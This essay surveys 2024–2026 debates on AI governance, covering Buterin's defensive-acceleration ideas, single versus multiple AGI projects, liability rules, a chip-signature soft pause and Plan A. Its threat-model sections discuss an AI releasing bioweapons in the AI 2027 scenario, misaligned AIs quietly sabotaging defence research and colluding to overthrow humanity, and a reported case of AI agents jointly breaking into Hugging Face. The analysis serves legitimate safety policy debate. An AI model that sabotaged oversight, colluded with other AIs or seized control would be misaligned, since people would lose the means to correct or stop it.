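These polls are weak evidence of what the general public thinks. The respondents chose to follow a cryptocurrency founder, and many people get into cryptocurrency because they distrust central institutions. Some respondents probably voted on more than one platform, so the nine results aren't independent. The question also left out more moderate options, such as several developers under strict supervision, and assumed that a ten-year delay was possible.

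The polls are more informative about Buterin's own followers. They preferred a ten-year delay by wide margins, which is surprising for fans of new technology. They also rejected all three monopolists, which suggests that a more international project would not have won them over. A proposal like MAGIC needs the whole world's cooperation, and it would have trouble getting it if even people who were afraid of AI refused to trust the project. But the polls can't show that the respondents were right, because a majority might prefer a delay to a monopoly even if the monopoly were safer.

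### One Western project or several?

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought examined a narrower question in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Their comparison of one project with several is a useful check on Buterin because it doesn't start from d/acc, although Davidson's later work on coups shows that he shares the worry about concentrated power.

They agree that a single project would end the race among Western companies, but they are less sure how it would affect the race with China. The United States might speed up by pooling its computing power, or slow down because the project would have more bureaucracy and no domestic competitor. China might respond to an official American project by starting a larger one of its own.

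The security advantage of a single project is also less certain than it seems. One large project could employ as many people and use as many chips as the companies it replaced, so a spy might have as many ways in. It would have more money for protection, but the government could also help several companies protect themselves. And a project plainly aimed at winning the race might provoke larger and earlier attacks.

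"Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?" argues most confidently that a single project would concentrate power. No other Western developer could check it, the rest of the world would have less access to advanced AI, and the government would be much more closely involved. The paper concludes that it's very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad overall, though its tentative guess is that it would be bad. It favours work on making either one project or several safer over work on bringing about a single project.

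This supports d/acc's position, but not the confidence with which its supporters hold it. The benefits of a single project are uncertain, while one of its main drawbacks is fairly clear, which is a good reason not to start one now. Someone who thought a race among companies was very likely to kill everyone could accept all of Hadshar and Davidson's points about power and still prefer a single project.

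### Objecting to the builders

Zvi also criticises Alexander, but his reasons differ from Buterin's. He thinks people building something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have an extremely good reason to continue. He calls such work "deontologically evil", or wrong in itself and not only because of its results, though he accepts that the benefits could in principle outweigh this. He completely rejects the excuse that somebody else would do it anyway. A project that answered to every government on Earth would satisfy many of Buterin's complaints, but Zvi could still object to it if it might kill everyone.

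He agrees with what he considers Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause probably won't happen and that many of the futures in which people survive will involve something like Plan C. But he disputes that asking people to quit would spoil those futures. He grants that Plan C would suffer if every careful researcher left, but a few more resignations might help both plans by drawing attention to the danger. He adds that Plan C could fail even if its approach to alignment can work. The companies might carry it out badly, which he expects given their current standards, or they might solve alignment and then use the resulting AI in a way that dooms everyone.

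Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander attacked the weakest form of unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that announces it has halted research on making its AI more capable, on terms that suit its own teams. It moves the affected staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if no one follows. Irving thinks this may be easier than promising to pause only if others do, because the company would then have to act on unclear evidence about its rivals.

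Irving's version is partly compatible with Plan C. A company with a six-month lead could stop for two months to see whether anyone followed, and if nobody did, it would still have about four months of its lead left to use. It would give up some of its fallback for a chance at something much better, a trade Alexander says he is willing to consider. If the lead were only two months, a pause of that length would use up all of it.

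EconoTimes reports that, besides quitting, Buterin suggests less confrontational options for people who think frontier AI is too dangerous, such as moving to work that is entirely for the public benefit or leaving the field quietly. Instead of Plan C, he proposes spreading defensive AI tools so widely that no organisation gains a decisive advantage.

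## Would a world of many AIs and strong defences be safe?

Buterin's alternative works only if defensive tools can hold off attackers that also have AI or are AI systems themselves. He calls his arguments for this speculative, and some of the best reasons to doubt them are in his own essays.

### Why would easy defence keep people free?

If stopping a $1 million attack costs $3 million, defenders can win only if they have at least three times as much to spend as the attackers. When defence costs less than attack, people can protect themselves against somebody richer, so the offence-defence balance matters to anyone worried about rule by a few. Where defence is hard, Buterin expects a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest.

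A funding experiment gave Buterin another reason to link defence with freedom. Gitcoin Grants, which uses small donations to decide how to share out a larger fund, had paid large sums to some Twitter influencers. For the next round, he proposed letting people pay to take money away from a project, and many hated the idea. He concluded that decentralized groups find it much harder to respond to harm than to reward good work, which is why even very democratic organisations often leave punishment to a central board. Better defences reduce the need for punishment. If vaccines arrive quickly, for example, nobody has to go after the people who spread a disease.

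Easy defence doesn't always make people free. Castles were good defences, but they mainly protected whoever owned them, and Buterin says he wants defence like Switzerland's, not like that of medieval lords. A heavily guarded data centre could also mainly protect the company or government that owns it, so it matters who owns the defences as well as how cheap they are.

Buterin also argues that a society can survive easy attack in one field if defence is easy in others. Cannons made castles useless, for example, but it isn't clear that they made attack easier in war as a whole. This argument works for armies, which can defend themselves in several ways. But a society needs a separate defence against each serious kind of attack, since secure computers can't protect anyone from an engineered virus.

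### Three routes to a takeover

In January 2025, Buterin said an AI could take over the world by hacking people's computers, creating a plague, or persuading people to trust it or to distrust one another. He matched these threats with cyber-defence, bio-defence and "info-defence", which means tools that help people recognise scams and falsehoods.

That July he applied the idea to the ending of *AI 2027* in which the leading company races on. In that ending, an AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities in 2030. They spread quietly until almost everyone carries them. Then a chemical spray triggers them, and drones kill the survivors.

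Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that in the AI 2027 scenario the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are today, even though medicine cures cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put filters and sensors in people's buildings. He expects superhuman AI to arrive later than 2027, which would leave more time to prepare.

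His defences against disease start with cleaner air and germ-killing ultraviolet light, which he thinks could cut transmission to a quarter. Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected could cut the remainder to a third, and strengthening the immune system in the airways could then reduce what is left by a third. Together these make transmission 18 times lower (he gives a range of 10 to 20), which he says would stop even measles.

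That is true only near the top of his range. Without immunity or precautions, one person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others. Dividing by 18 leaves one or fewer, so the outbreak shrinks. Dividing by 10 leaves 1.2 to 1.8, so the disease keeps spreading. Nearly everyone would also have to adopt the measures. If the measures covered only half of the occasions when people infect each other, someone who would otherwise have infected 15 people would still infect about eight.

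Early warning may matter more, because the attack in *AI 2027* depends on nobody noticing it. Ordinary PCR tests look for known genetic sequences. Buterin wants sensors that can also detect unfamiliar viruses, and he doubts that a dozen such viruses could spread worldwide without setting off an alarm.

He admits that his measures don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules. He also expects a biological war against an AI to be extremely dangerous whatever people do. But the defences might deter an attack even if they couldn't win such a war. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance of partial failure could be enough to stop it from attacking. Deterrence would work less well against an AI that could wait until it had become stronger or gained control of the defences.

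Persuasion is harder to defend against because people disagree about what counts as an attack. Buterin wants people to have more varied sources of information and AI on their own devices that is loyal to them. A person facing a superhuman persuader would then have help from an AI only slightly weaker than the persuader. An early example of such AI is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that checks links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumours on the user's phone. Buterin doubts that everyone could have this kind of protection in time, so he would settle at first for protecting politicians, civil servants and some programmers.

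Eliezer Yudkowsky wasn't persuaded. In the discussion under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), he asked why, before chatbot-induced psychosis appeared, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of it. His example shows that even when the technology for a defence exists, somebody still has to foresee the harm and pay for the defence in advance.

The three defences also depend on one another. Local authorities can't organise quarantines if Consensus-1 controls them, switches off their equipment or convinces the public that no threat exists. Buterin thinks governments could still choose locally developed, open-source security systems, but might get lazy and all rely on one supplier, such as the American data company Palantir.

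### What follows for plans that rely on one dominant power?

In *AI 2027*, the leading AI can easily get rid of everyone else, so people's only hope is to make it benevolent. Buterin thinks people can also influence how easy that is. He argues that defence is unrealistic precisely in the worlds where one actor gets very far ahead. A plan to build one dominant AI could therefore create the helplessness that made its supporters want a benevolent AI. If that AI were misaligned, nobody would have the means to resist it.

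He concludes that opposing open weights becomes riskier, because other people need AI good enough to defend themselves with. Racing to beat China also becomes riskier, because he sees dominance as a source of danger rather than a safety margin. He favours publicly owned AI projects, which could spread the technology and help the people who run essential services adopt defences quickly. But he still supports alignment research, transparency rules for AI laboratories and slower progress towards superintelligence, and he doesn't think making frontier AI open source justifies speeding up its development.

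Buterin also wants more defences that "armor the sheep" and fewer that "hunt down all the wolves". Hunting down every threat would take universal surveillance, which only a dominant power could run. A hostile AI that captured the surveillance system could use it against the people it was meant to protect.

The two sides are closer than the argument over *AI 2027* suggests. Kokotajlo, who led the scenario, agreed in 2025 that people shouldn't assume a single dominant AI is the only way forward. In July 2026 his organisation proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The two sides still disagree about whether defences would work once the most capable AI systems were misaligned.

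### Who would build the defences?

Buterin's loyal assistants couldn't exist in the story he criticises because, as Kokotajlo points out, nobody in that ending ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Abram Demski, another commenter, adds that all the best AIs belong to one coalition, so the defences would have to come from the AIs they were meant to stop. If a defence could prevent a takeover, those AIs could fail to invent it or produce a poor version.

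Kokotajlo thought the AIs could do this without giving themselves away, by visibly working on many worthwhile projects and neglecting only those that would stop them. Tom Davidson suggested that a company could catch them by asking its AI for the 50 most promising defences, asking human experts for their own list, and becoming suspicious if the AI missed a great idea. Kokotajlo replied that some employees would suspect sabotage, but others would see an ordinary difference of opinion, and they might never agree to shut the AI down. Lukas Finnveden thought that if the whole company took the danger seriously, its pressure could have a substantial effect.

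Kokotajlo's objection applies much less to simple defences. An engineer can test an air filter without relying on an AI. She couldn't easily check a system that reprograms people's immune systems against each new virus, although it might protect them better. This is a good reason to install the simpler defences now, before people have to worry that an AI designed them to fail.

Kokotajlo also thinks a six-month lead is probably too large for a defending AI to overcome. *AI 2027* describes superintelligent copies that think 2,400 times faster than people, so each could do 1,200 years of thinking in those six months. Davidson answered that a six-month delay seems fine because building things in the physical world takes years. That is convincing for factories and robot armies, but less so for a virus, which requires much less construction.

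Kokotajlo would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. But at least one of them would still need an aligned AI, and he expects alignment work to delay a careful company by more than three months. Open models already trail the frontier by about four months or more.

### Would many AIs keep one another in check?

Buterin's 2023 essay discusses "polytheistic AI", the idea that many people and companies should build AI so that no system becomes far more powerful than the rest. He worries that this balance is unstable. The share of the Ethereum network run by its leading program, Prysm, fell from above 70 percent to below 45 percent, but only because Ethereum's supporters worked to stop any one program from running more than half. Many other markets have turned out to be natural monopolies.

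He explained the mathematics to 80,000 Hours. If every AI grows exponentially at the same percentage rate, one that starts 10 percent ahead stays 10 percent ahead. But the gap widens if more capable AIs grow at a faster percentage rate. Suppose this rate is proportional to capability, so that an AI twice as capable grows at twice the rate. By the time the follower is ten times as capable as it was at the start, the leader is 11 times as capable as the follower. Shortages of chips or electricity might prevent such growth, but nobody can rely on them to occur before the gap becomes dangerous.

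This is hard to reconcile with Buterin's 2025 advice to maintain a balance of power by spreading AI. He could reply that constant effort can maintain a balance, as it did in Ethereum. But the people who corrected Ethereum's balance were in charge of the software, and he writes in his own essay that once AIs are more powerful than humans, no force can restore the balance.

A stable group of AIs might also cooperate against people. In the discussion that Kokotajlo started, Finnveden argued that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they would probably overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. Demski noted that even hundreds of companies would train their AIs with similar methods and data. The agents that joined forces against Hugging Face show that AI systems can cooperate without being told to. But they came from one company and faced similar tasks,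 so they are weaker evidence about how rival companies' systems would behave.

Another commenter wondered whether one misaligned AI might side with humans if they promised it 80 percent of all future resources, since an alliance with two other AIs would leave it only a third. Thane Ruthenis replied that humans couldn't enforce the deal, so the AI would betray them once it no longer needed them. The AI could offer proof of its honesty, but they might not be able to tell whether the proof was genuine.

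Having many AIs therefore helps mainly if at least one of the strongest is on people's side. If five companies each had an independent 30 percent chance of aligning their AI, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 83 percent. If they all used the same flawed method, it could be as low as 30 percent. Similar arithmetic supported the opposite conclusion in the case for a single project, because five companies also have five chances of an accident. The offence-defence balance determines which calculation matters more. Having several developers makes people safer if one aligned AI can protect everybody from the others, but less safe if one misaligned AI can destroy everybody despite the others.

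### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a broader case against decentralized safety in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. People have become very good at drawing balls but can't put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are technologies that do both good and harm, and a black ball is a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it.

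His best-known example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. Real nuclear weapons need materials that are very hard to produce. If anyone could have made one at home from glass, metal and a source of electricity, even a few people who wanted to destroy a city would have been enough to end modern urban life.

Bostrom thinks the world is especially exposed because states can't reliably stop individuals from acting in secret, no authority can reliably settle global problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilization if they could. He hypothesizes that technology will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless these conditions change a great deal. The tag that Buterin objects to, which would record everyone all the time, comes from this paper. Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could also make tyranny easier.

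He doesn't expect good defences to be enough, and some invented numbers show why. If ten million people could make a weapon and one in a million tried each year, there would be ten attempts a year. Defences that stopped 99 percent of them would still have about a 63 percent chance of failing at least once within a decade.

Buterin's answer is to make the world less vulnerable, but Kokotajlo doubts that this is always possible. His example is murder, which people deal with by catching murderers because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. Buterin had used almost the same example in 2023, when he said that nobody wants to live in a world where everyone has to wear literal body armour. Both therefore accept that defence won't work in every field. It looks well suited to airborne disease, since cleaner air protects everyone in a room without anyone having to identify the attacker, but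 there would be few defences to install against a bomb that anyone could make at home.

Bostrom's argument applies only if some technology would give ordinary people a hugely destructive weapon that defenders couldn't counter, and nobody knows whether such a technology exists. The argument is also less helpful when the danger comes from the government conducting the surveillance. But d/acc would reach its limit if AI provided such a weapon, because a decentralized society would then have to accept repeated disasters or give somebody much more power to prevent them.

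### Does AI help hackers more than defenders?

Cyber security offers better evidence than biology or persuasion because people can measure how well AI attacks a computer. In the AISI tests from July 2026, which look bad for defenders, one open model's attempts to break into a simulated company network cost little more than a dollar each. Meanwhile, the Glasswing partners were finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them.

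But AISI was measuring attackers, so its results don't show how the same network would fare if its owner had first used an equally good model to repair it. In September 2026, Buterin argued that defenders would eventually have the advantage. CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto* quotes him as calling cyber security "naturally defense-favoring once people get their shit together".

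An attacker traditionally has to find only one flaw, while a defender has to close them all, and the experts who look for flaws are scarce and expensive. According to iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin apuesta el 90% de su fortuna* (2026), Buterin thinks AI changes this by making constant checking cheap. If a program has 100 flaws and its developers use AI to remove 90 before release, attackers with the same model will probably miss many of the remaining ten, because that model has already failed to find them. The danger comes when a better model appears, since attackers may use it before the developers do.

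Buterin would therefore like to prove that a program has no flaws of a given kind, which would end the contest to find them first.

### What does a proof of security leave out?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program always matches an exact description of what its developers intended, called a specification. Another program checks every step of the proof. Writing such proofs used to take more work than writing the software itself, but Buterin thinks AI can now write them. *AI + Formal Verification* summarises his May 2026 post, in which he expects programmers to write very fast low-level code and prove that it matches a simpler description.

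Machine-checked proofs partly answer the worry about AIs that sabotage defences. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because the checking program will reject a false one. Ruthenis argued that a superintelligence could exploit bugs in the checker or mislead people about what a proof meant. The checker can be a fairly small program that many people inspect, so the greater risk is probably that people will misunderstand what a proof means.

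People still have to judge whether a specification describes what they want, as an example from zkSecurity, a security firm, shows. One specification says that an operation in Ethereum's software adds two 256-bit numbers, which can be up to 78 digits long. A programmer doesn't need to understand the twenty lines of proof that follow if the checker accepts them. But this kind of addition goes back to zero after its highest number, like a car's odometer. Software that used it to total an account could be correctly proved to match its specification and still wipe out a very large balance, because the developers had specified the wrong thing.

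Buterin argues, according to CoinGape, that if AI can prove Fermat's Last Theorem and solve the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, it can also prove that a complicated program is secure. The comparison is reasonable for the difficulty of the proof, but Fermat's theorem takes one line to state, and Buterin acknowledges that no one can define a secure cryptocurrency wallet that briefly. The definition has to cover forged messages, stolen keys and hacked servers, and he says it can run to more than a thousand lines and still miss something.

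How much a proof helps therefore depends on the software. According to *Buterin'den kriptoda yapay zeka korkusuna yanıt*, a Turkish news report, Buterin expects proofs to work best for messaging protocols, cryptography and sandboxes, where developers can describe fairly briefly what the software should do. For a user interface, the description could be as long as the code.

A proof also doesn't cover the parts that developers left out. CoinTurk's *Buterin ileri düzey yapay zeka ile doğrulanmış yazılımın kripto güvenliğinde dönüştürücü rol* mentions hardware flaws and the difficulty of verifying every component. Developers used to verify only the code they considered critical, but a mistake elsewhere could still let an attacker in. Buterin now wants them to verify whole programs and to make the underlying operating systems and hardware verifiable.

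Even then, most proofs about encrypted systems would assume that attackers can't solve certain mathematical problems quickly, which nobody has proved. If an AI found a fast solution, the proofs would still be valid, but they would no longer protect anyone. Buterin himself warned in October 2026 that AI could weaken cryptographic systems (Ishtiaque, 2026, *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*).

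Buterin's optimism about defence is thus mostly about the long run, while AISI's results describe cyber security now. According to Faridi's *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Argues AI Is Undermining Crypto Security Assumptions*, he told a conference in November that AI was undoing old assumptions, such as the belief that software contains only a moderate number of undiscovered flaws. Even if he is right about the long run, a hospital that runs old, unverified software could spend years exposed to cheap attacks.

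### Buterin and Shapira

Liron Shapira, an investor who hosts *Doom Debates*, a show about AI risk, gave a 50 percent chance that bitcoin would lose more than half its value within two years because AI would undermine its security. Buterin rejected this forecast days before he made his September argument about cyber security. iProUP reports that he said about 90 percent of his wealth was in effect already a bet against the forecast. He thought AI was very unlikely to break the hashing, a kind of mathematical scrambling, that secures Bitcoin.

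His wealth is some evidence that he means what he says, but he cofounded Ethereum and held a lot of cryptocurrency long before this argument. Bitcoin's price could also halve for reasons unrelated to AI. And the bet can't show how worried he is about extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings.

The two have also debated whether d/acc can protect people from superintelligence at all. Shapira claims that "godlike" superintelligence is coming soon, that developers won't align the first superintelligences, and that even with aligned superintelligence "the equilibrium is lethal". The last claim is the most direct challenge to d/acc. If many people own superintelligent AIs that obey them perfectly, and attack is easier than defence, one owner who wants to cause a catastrophe may be able to.

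Buterin had already given an answer for computer security. *AI 2027* describes 100 million copies of a superintelligent AI working at enormous speed. Buterin argues that if they can't write software without serious flaws, superintelligence is much less powerful than *AI 2027* assumes. If they can, defenders with similar AI could use it to secure their computers.

That answer assumes defenders have similar AI, and it doesn't cover attacks on anything besides computers. Demski objects that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any people can list in advance. Defences against hacking, disease and persuasion would then leave a gap that nobody had thought of. Some protections, such as the local supplies of food and power that Buterin recommends for surviving nuclear war, don't depend on guessing the method. They might help people live through an unexpected attack, but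 they wouldn't help much against an AI prepared to hunt down the survivors.

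## Can AI be slowed without giving someone control over it?

Even defences that would work against a hostile AI take time to build. Cleaner air requires new equipment in millions of buildings, and proving software secure requires programmers to rewrite much of the software people rely on. That delay underlies the criticism Buterin found most compelling, that people must also slow dangerous AI if it is only a few years away. His critics thought AGI might arrive in three years and superintelligence three years after that, and they wanted regulation strong enough to upset powerful people.

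Arguing for slowing AI is awkward for d/acc because it requires power over people who want to go faster. *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI*, a 2024 post about Buterin's 80,000 Hours interview, describes its writer's surprise at how much opposition to AI regulation comes from fear of centralised power. Buterin shares that fear. In January 2025 he considered what regulation he would support if the risk were high and superintelligence might be five years away, and looked for rules that would give officials and companies as little extra control as possible.

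Buterin began with SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and for modified versions that cost more than $10 million. It would also have made developers liable if they took too little care. Many opponents called it a threat to open source. Buterin disagreed, because the thresholds were so high that even Meta's Llama 3 was probably exempt.

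His own objection was that the bill fitted the AI of 2024 too closely. DeepSeek had since trained V3, then among the best models, for a reported $6 million, and OpenAI's o1 had shifted some of the cost from training a model to running it. Lowering the bill's threshold enough to cover V3 would also have covered many harmless models from small developers.

### Who should pay for the damage?

Buterin's first answer was liability, which lets people who are harmed sue those responsible. It doesn't depend on how developers build their models, and no official has to judge in advance which ones are dangerous, though someone still has to decide whom victims can sue.

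Buterin would start by making users liable, because they decide what an AI system does. Suppose an autonomous agent would save a chemical company $200,000 a year compared with a supervised tool, but has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $50 million accident. If the company must pay for accidents, they would cost it an average of $500,000 a year, more than the agent saves, so the supervised tool is the better choice. User liability therefore favours the "mecha suits" he wants over agents that act alone.

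The usual objection to making users liable is that they may be anonymous or too poor to pay damages. If the chemical company had only $5 million, it could lose no more than that, so its expected loss would be $50,000 a year. It would then gain by using the agent, while its victims would bear most of the losses. Buterin replies that the average customer of an AI developer is large enough to sue, so developers would still want to sell products that don't expose their customers to lawsuits. But he accepts that someone with enough money to take proper care should also be liable.

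Liability could fall on the deployer, which offers a model to users as a service, or the developer, which builds it. Neither has much control over what people do with an open model on their own machines. Buterin thinks this is manageable because the most powerful models will probably be closed. He compares developer liability to a tax on control, under which a company that keeps control of its product must use some of that control for the public's benefit. But a developer could avoid this tax by publishing the model's weights. That would spread power, but nobody could then recall the model if it turned out to be misaligned.

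His most unusual suggestion is to make owners liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to help cause a catastrophe. Under this rule, if the agents that broke into Hugging Face had used its servers to shut down a power grid, Hugging Face would have been liable as well as OpenAI. Everyone with a server or a biology laboratory would have a strong reason to secure it. But the rule would also punish victims of hacking, and a small hospital unable to bear that risk might move all its systems to one of the largest cloud companies. The rule is meant to strengthen decentralized defence, but it could leave fewer companies running the world's computers.

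Liability carries fairly little risk of concentrating power, since many separate courts apply it, although large companies can afford more lawyers. Buterin warns against imposing it everywhere, because small innovators benefit from not having to fear lawsuits. Liability is much weaker as a protection against an AI takeover, because a company pays only after the harm, and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction. A developer racing to build superintelligence may also expect either to make enough money to pay any damages or to fail so badly that damages no longer matter.

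### A switch for industrial chips

If liability were not enough, Buterin would support having the ability to impose a soft pause, which would cut the world's available AI computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. He thinks a year in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

In his most detailed version, every new industrial AI chip would contain a trusted component that checks each week for three digital signatures. A digital signature is a piece of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties, would each hold a key. If any body refused to sign, the chips would stop working.

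The same signatures would work on every chip, and the chips could also require proof that the signers had published them on a blockchain. The signers therefore couldn't stop one company's chips and leave a favoured rival's running, or secretly exempt an army. Buterin would exclude consumer hardware. He thinks the nuisance of going online every week for a signature would create pressure against extending the scheme to laptops.

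The soft pause gives its signers the power to stop AI but not the power to use it. They could only leave everyone, including themselves, without a superintelligence, whereas whoever runs a single frontier AI project has one that everyone else lacks. Someone who fears rule by a few would therefore find the soft pause much more acceptable than a single project.

The soft pause would also block harmless uses of AI, because the lock would stop a chip that answers a doctor's questions as well as one that trains a dangerous model. By contrast, Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and people could still use ChatGPT exactly as they do today. The more people depend on AI, the harder it would be for a signer to withhold a signature.

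### Could the signers become rulers?

Buterin doesn't name the three bodies or say who would appoint their leaders. National governments probably would, as they do for most international organisations, so the signers would be only as independent as those governments allowed. An international body could also be as slow to recognise a dangerous AI as the World Health Organization was to acknowledge that Covid is airborne.

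Requiring all three signatures makes a late response less likely, because any one body can start a pause by withholding its signature. If each has an independent 50 percent chance of recognising a real emergency in time, at least one will do so 87.5 percent of the time. But if each also has a 2 percent chance per year of withholding its signature for a bad reason, such as a political quarrel or a lost key, the chance of needlessly shutting down the world's industrial AI is about 6 percent per year.

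A signer could also use the threat of a shutdown to make demands. The threat would be modest at first but could be enormous in an economy that ran on AI. If any two of the three signatures were enough to keep the chips running, no single body could shut them down, but two would have to withhold their signatures to start a pause. The signers would still find it hard to rule for long, because they would have no superintelligence of their own and governments could start making chips without the lock.

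The danger is greater if a signer answers to a government with secret chips. A pause would do that government little harm and cripple its rivals, so the government would have a reason to call for one without an emergency or to prolong one called in a real emergency.

### What about chips without the lock?

Only new chips would have the lock. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year and every new industrial chip has the lock from tomorrow. If owners kept their old chips, these would still provide 10 percent of the total after 3.3 years, so the signers could not make a 90 percent cut before then. They could not make a 99 percent cut for 6.6 years. Governments could shorten the wait by collecting old chips, but that would be much more intrusive than requiring weekly signatures.

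A state could also build chips outside the system. Scott Alexander thinks this would be hard to do secretly on a large scale, because only a few companies can design AI chips and only a few factories can make them. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) reports an estimate that the United States and China could together trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, leaving 1.5 percent that a determined cheat might hide.

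A deep pause would make even a small hidden share of computing power important. If one state hid 1.5 percent of the world's computing power and the signers cut the rest by 99 percent, the state that cheated would have more than everyone else combined, who would share slightly less than 1 percent of the original total. A 90 percent cut would leave the others with almost 10 percent. A shallower pause therefore does less to stop a runaway AI but gives a cheat much less of an advantage.

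### How long before better algorithms cancel the cut?

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they make up for a tenfold cut in about 2.1 years. The general formula is the logarithm of the cut divided by the logarithm of the yearly improvement. The rates below are assumptions:

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Time to offset a 90 percent cut | Time to offset a 99 percent cut |
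|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

"Offset" means that developers could again do what they could on the day the pause began. They would still be far behind where they would have been without the pause, because they would normally have gained both better algorithms and more chips.

For a pause of one or two years, a 99 percent cut is therefore enough at all three rates, but fast algorithmic progress could offset a 90 percent cut before the pause ended. The cut could also slow that progress, because both experiments to test new algorithms and AI systems that do research require chips. If progress slowed from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, even a 90 percent cut would last more than five years. How much it would slow is uncertain, because scarce computing power would also give researchers a strong reason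 to work on efficiency.

Ending the pause could also be dangerous. After two years of threefold annual progress, turning all the chips back on would give developers nine times as much effective computing power as they had before the pause. Since the signatures work on every chip or none, the signers couldn't restart the chips a few at a time, so the lock would need a way to let chips run slowly at first.

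Buterin calls both liability and the soft pause stopgaps. He expects laptops to catch up with today's supercomputers in about five years, and his scheme exempts laptops, so a pause would help only if people used the time to improve their defences or solve alignment.

### Is the hardware ready?

Buterin's lock is still only a design. In 2025 he cited proposals for simpler measures, such as registering AI hardware and verifying its location. With these, governments would know where chips are, but not what their owners do with them.

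Monitoring what happens inside a data centre is harder. In July 2026 Alexander, who had recently recommended grants to organisations working on the technology, expected it to take another one or two years. A lock would also have to withstand attack by the chip's owner, which might be a government with excellent engineers and unlimited physical access. Buterin suggests random inspections to verify that the scheme is working. If superintelligence were less than three years away, governments would have to start installing such hardware almost as soon as it worked.

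### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, published Plan A, its proposal for slowing AI, in July 2026. Plan A is a year-by-year story, ending in 2040, of what might happen if the American government made only good choices and everyone else behaved realistically. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, says it is meant as a minimum standard for other plans. He later used the name more loosely for any plan that works towards a global pause, as Zvi explains in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.

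In the story, the president proposes a joint system of regulation to China, which accepts because it has similar fears about AI and, since it is losing the race, would be better off with a tie. The two governments then take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres. Each sends auditors to the other's data centres and chip factories, so it can check whether the other is training something dangerous without having to trust it.

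Under Plan A, the two countries have to finish their work on safety within a decade or two, so the plan doesn't aim to go as slowly as possible. Alexander expects the agreement to break down eventually, as arms control treaties often do. The United States and Russia kept their limits on nuclear weapons for decades, but the last treaty expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The AI Futures Project also calculates that the hidden 1.5 percent of chips could produce a dangerous military AI in somewhat more than a decade. Better algorithms would eventually let a few scattered supercomputers do what now takes a data centre the size of a city.

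This is the strongest of the 2026 proposals for addressing the danger of losing control of AI. It would give researchers years instead of weeks and remove most of the pressure to hurry. Unlike the soft pause, it could also stop a dangerous training run while allowing medical research to continue.

But governments that can distinguish between uses can also favour their friends. A president who disliked a company could refuse it a licence, and the company would have nowhere else to buy chips. Alexander describes the countries that host the remaining chip companies and factories as "client states kept on very short leashes". Keeping them under such control makes the plan easier to enforce but much less attractive to the people who live there. China and the United States would check each other, but nobody could stop them if they agreed to keep everyone else weak.

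Buterin wrote in 2025 that it would be better to limit everyone equally than to follow Aschenbrenner's plan for America to win the AI race and then dictate terms. Plan A comes much closer to equal limits than Aschenbrenner's plan does, since it restricts both of the two strongest countries. It would come closer still if other countries could send auditors and help decide who gets a licence.

### Amodei's speed limit

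In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in September that companies must improve their models' abilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He doesn't want a pause, and he expected progress to "still seem fast". On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out principles for a law.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists five proposals. Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine each model, and the government could block an unsafe one. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to employees'. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before going further, and a new model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help build its successor.

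The waiting period is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, reports that Anthropic already makes each new frontier model wait 14 days, with an exception for safety work. Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six and a 90-day wait four. If each generation were twice as capable as the last, capability would multiply in a year by about 67 million with the 14-day wait, 64 with the 60-day wait and 16 with the 90-day wait.

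Given those numbers, a short delay could matter a great deal if AI did all the research. But the rule limits how often companies can improve their models without limiting the size of each improvement. The exception for safety work could also become a loophole, because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably usually makes it more useful too.

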